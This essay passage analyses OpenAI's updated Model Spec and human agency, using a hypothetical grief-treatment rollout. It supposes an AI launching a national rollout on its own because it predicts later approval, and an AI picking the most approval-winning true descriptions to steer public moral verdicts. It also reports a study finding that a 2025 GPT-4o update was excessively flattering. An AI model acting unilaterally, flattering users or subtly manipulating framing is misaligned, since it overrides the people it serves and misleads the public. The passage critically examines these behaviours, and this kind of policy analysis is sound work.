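Some developers publish rules about how their models should treat people's choices. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. One of the Spec's five basic values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

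*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new Model Spec that deal directly with predicted judgments. They say a model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think. The model may raise these considerations, but it must not act as though the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make later. The spec also criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval", and says that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

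In the grief treatment case, this would forbid an AI from starting a national rollout on its own because it expects most adults to approve in five years, but it would not forbid a hospital manager from starting one on the AI's advice. The rules protect the decisions of the people who instruct the model, while most of the adults whose verdict is being predicted never talk to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that the company doesn't have its models act on its own view of what is good for society because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an AI that writes the more favourable description at a hospital's request can influence the public's moral verdict without anyone at OpenAI having taken a view.

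The firmest rule against this is one of the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In an earlier version, the company promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged. Whether this rule covers choosing the more favourable of two true descriptions depends on what counts as manipulation. Using personal data to choose a different description for each adult seems more likely to break the rule than giving everyone the same favourable description, even if the difference in approval is only five points.

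Among other changes, users can now override the duty to control and communicate side effects, which used to be a rule that only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz relays the opinion of Anthropic's Claude Opus that this makes little practical difference, but a hospital could perhaps tell a model to disregard how a rollout would affect public attitudes. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, such as a treatment that people would refuse today but will probably be glad of later.

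Published rules also describe intentions more than behaviour. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new version of its rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' specifications, reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules already prohibited this. Users noticed because the flattery was obvious. An AI that always chose the description most likely to win approval would be harder to catch, since each description would be true and most readers would probably call it balanced.
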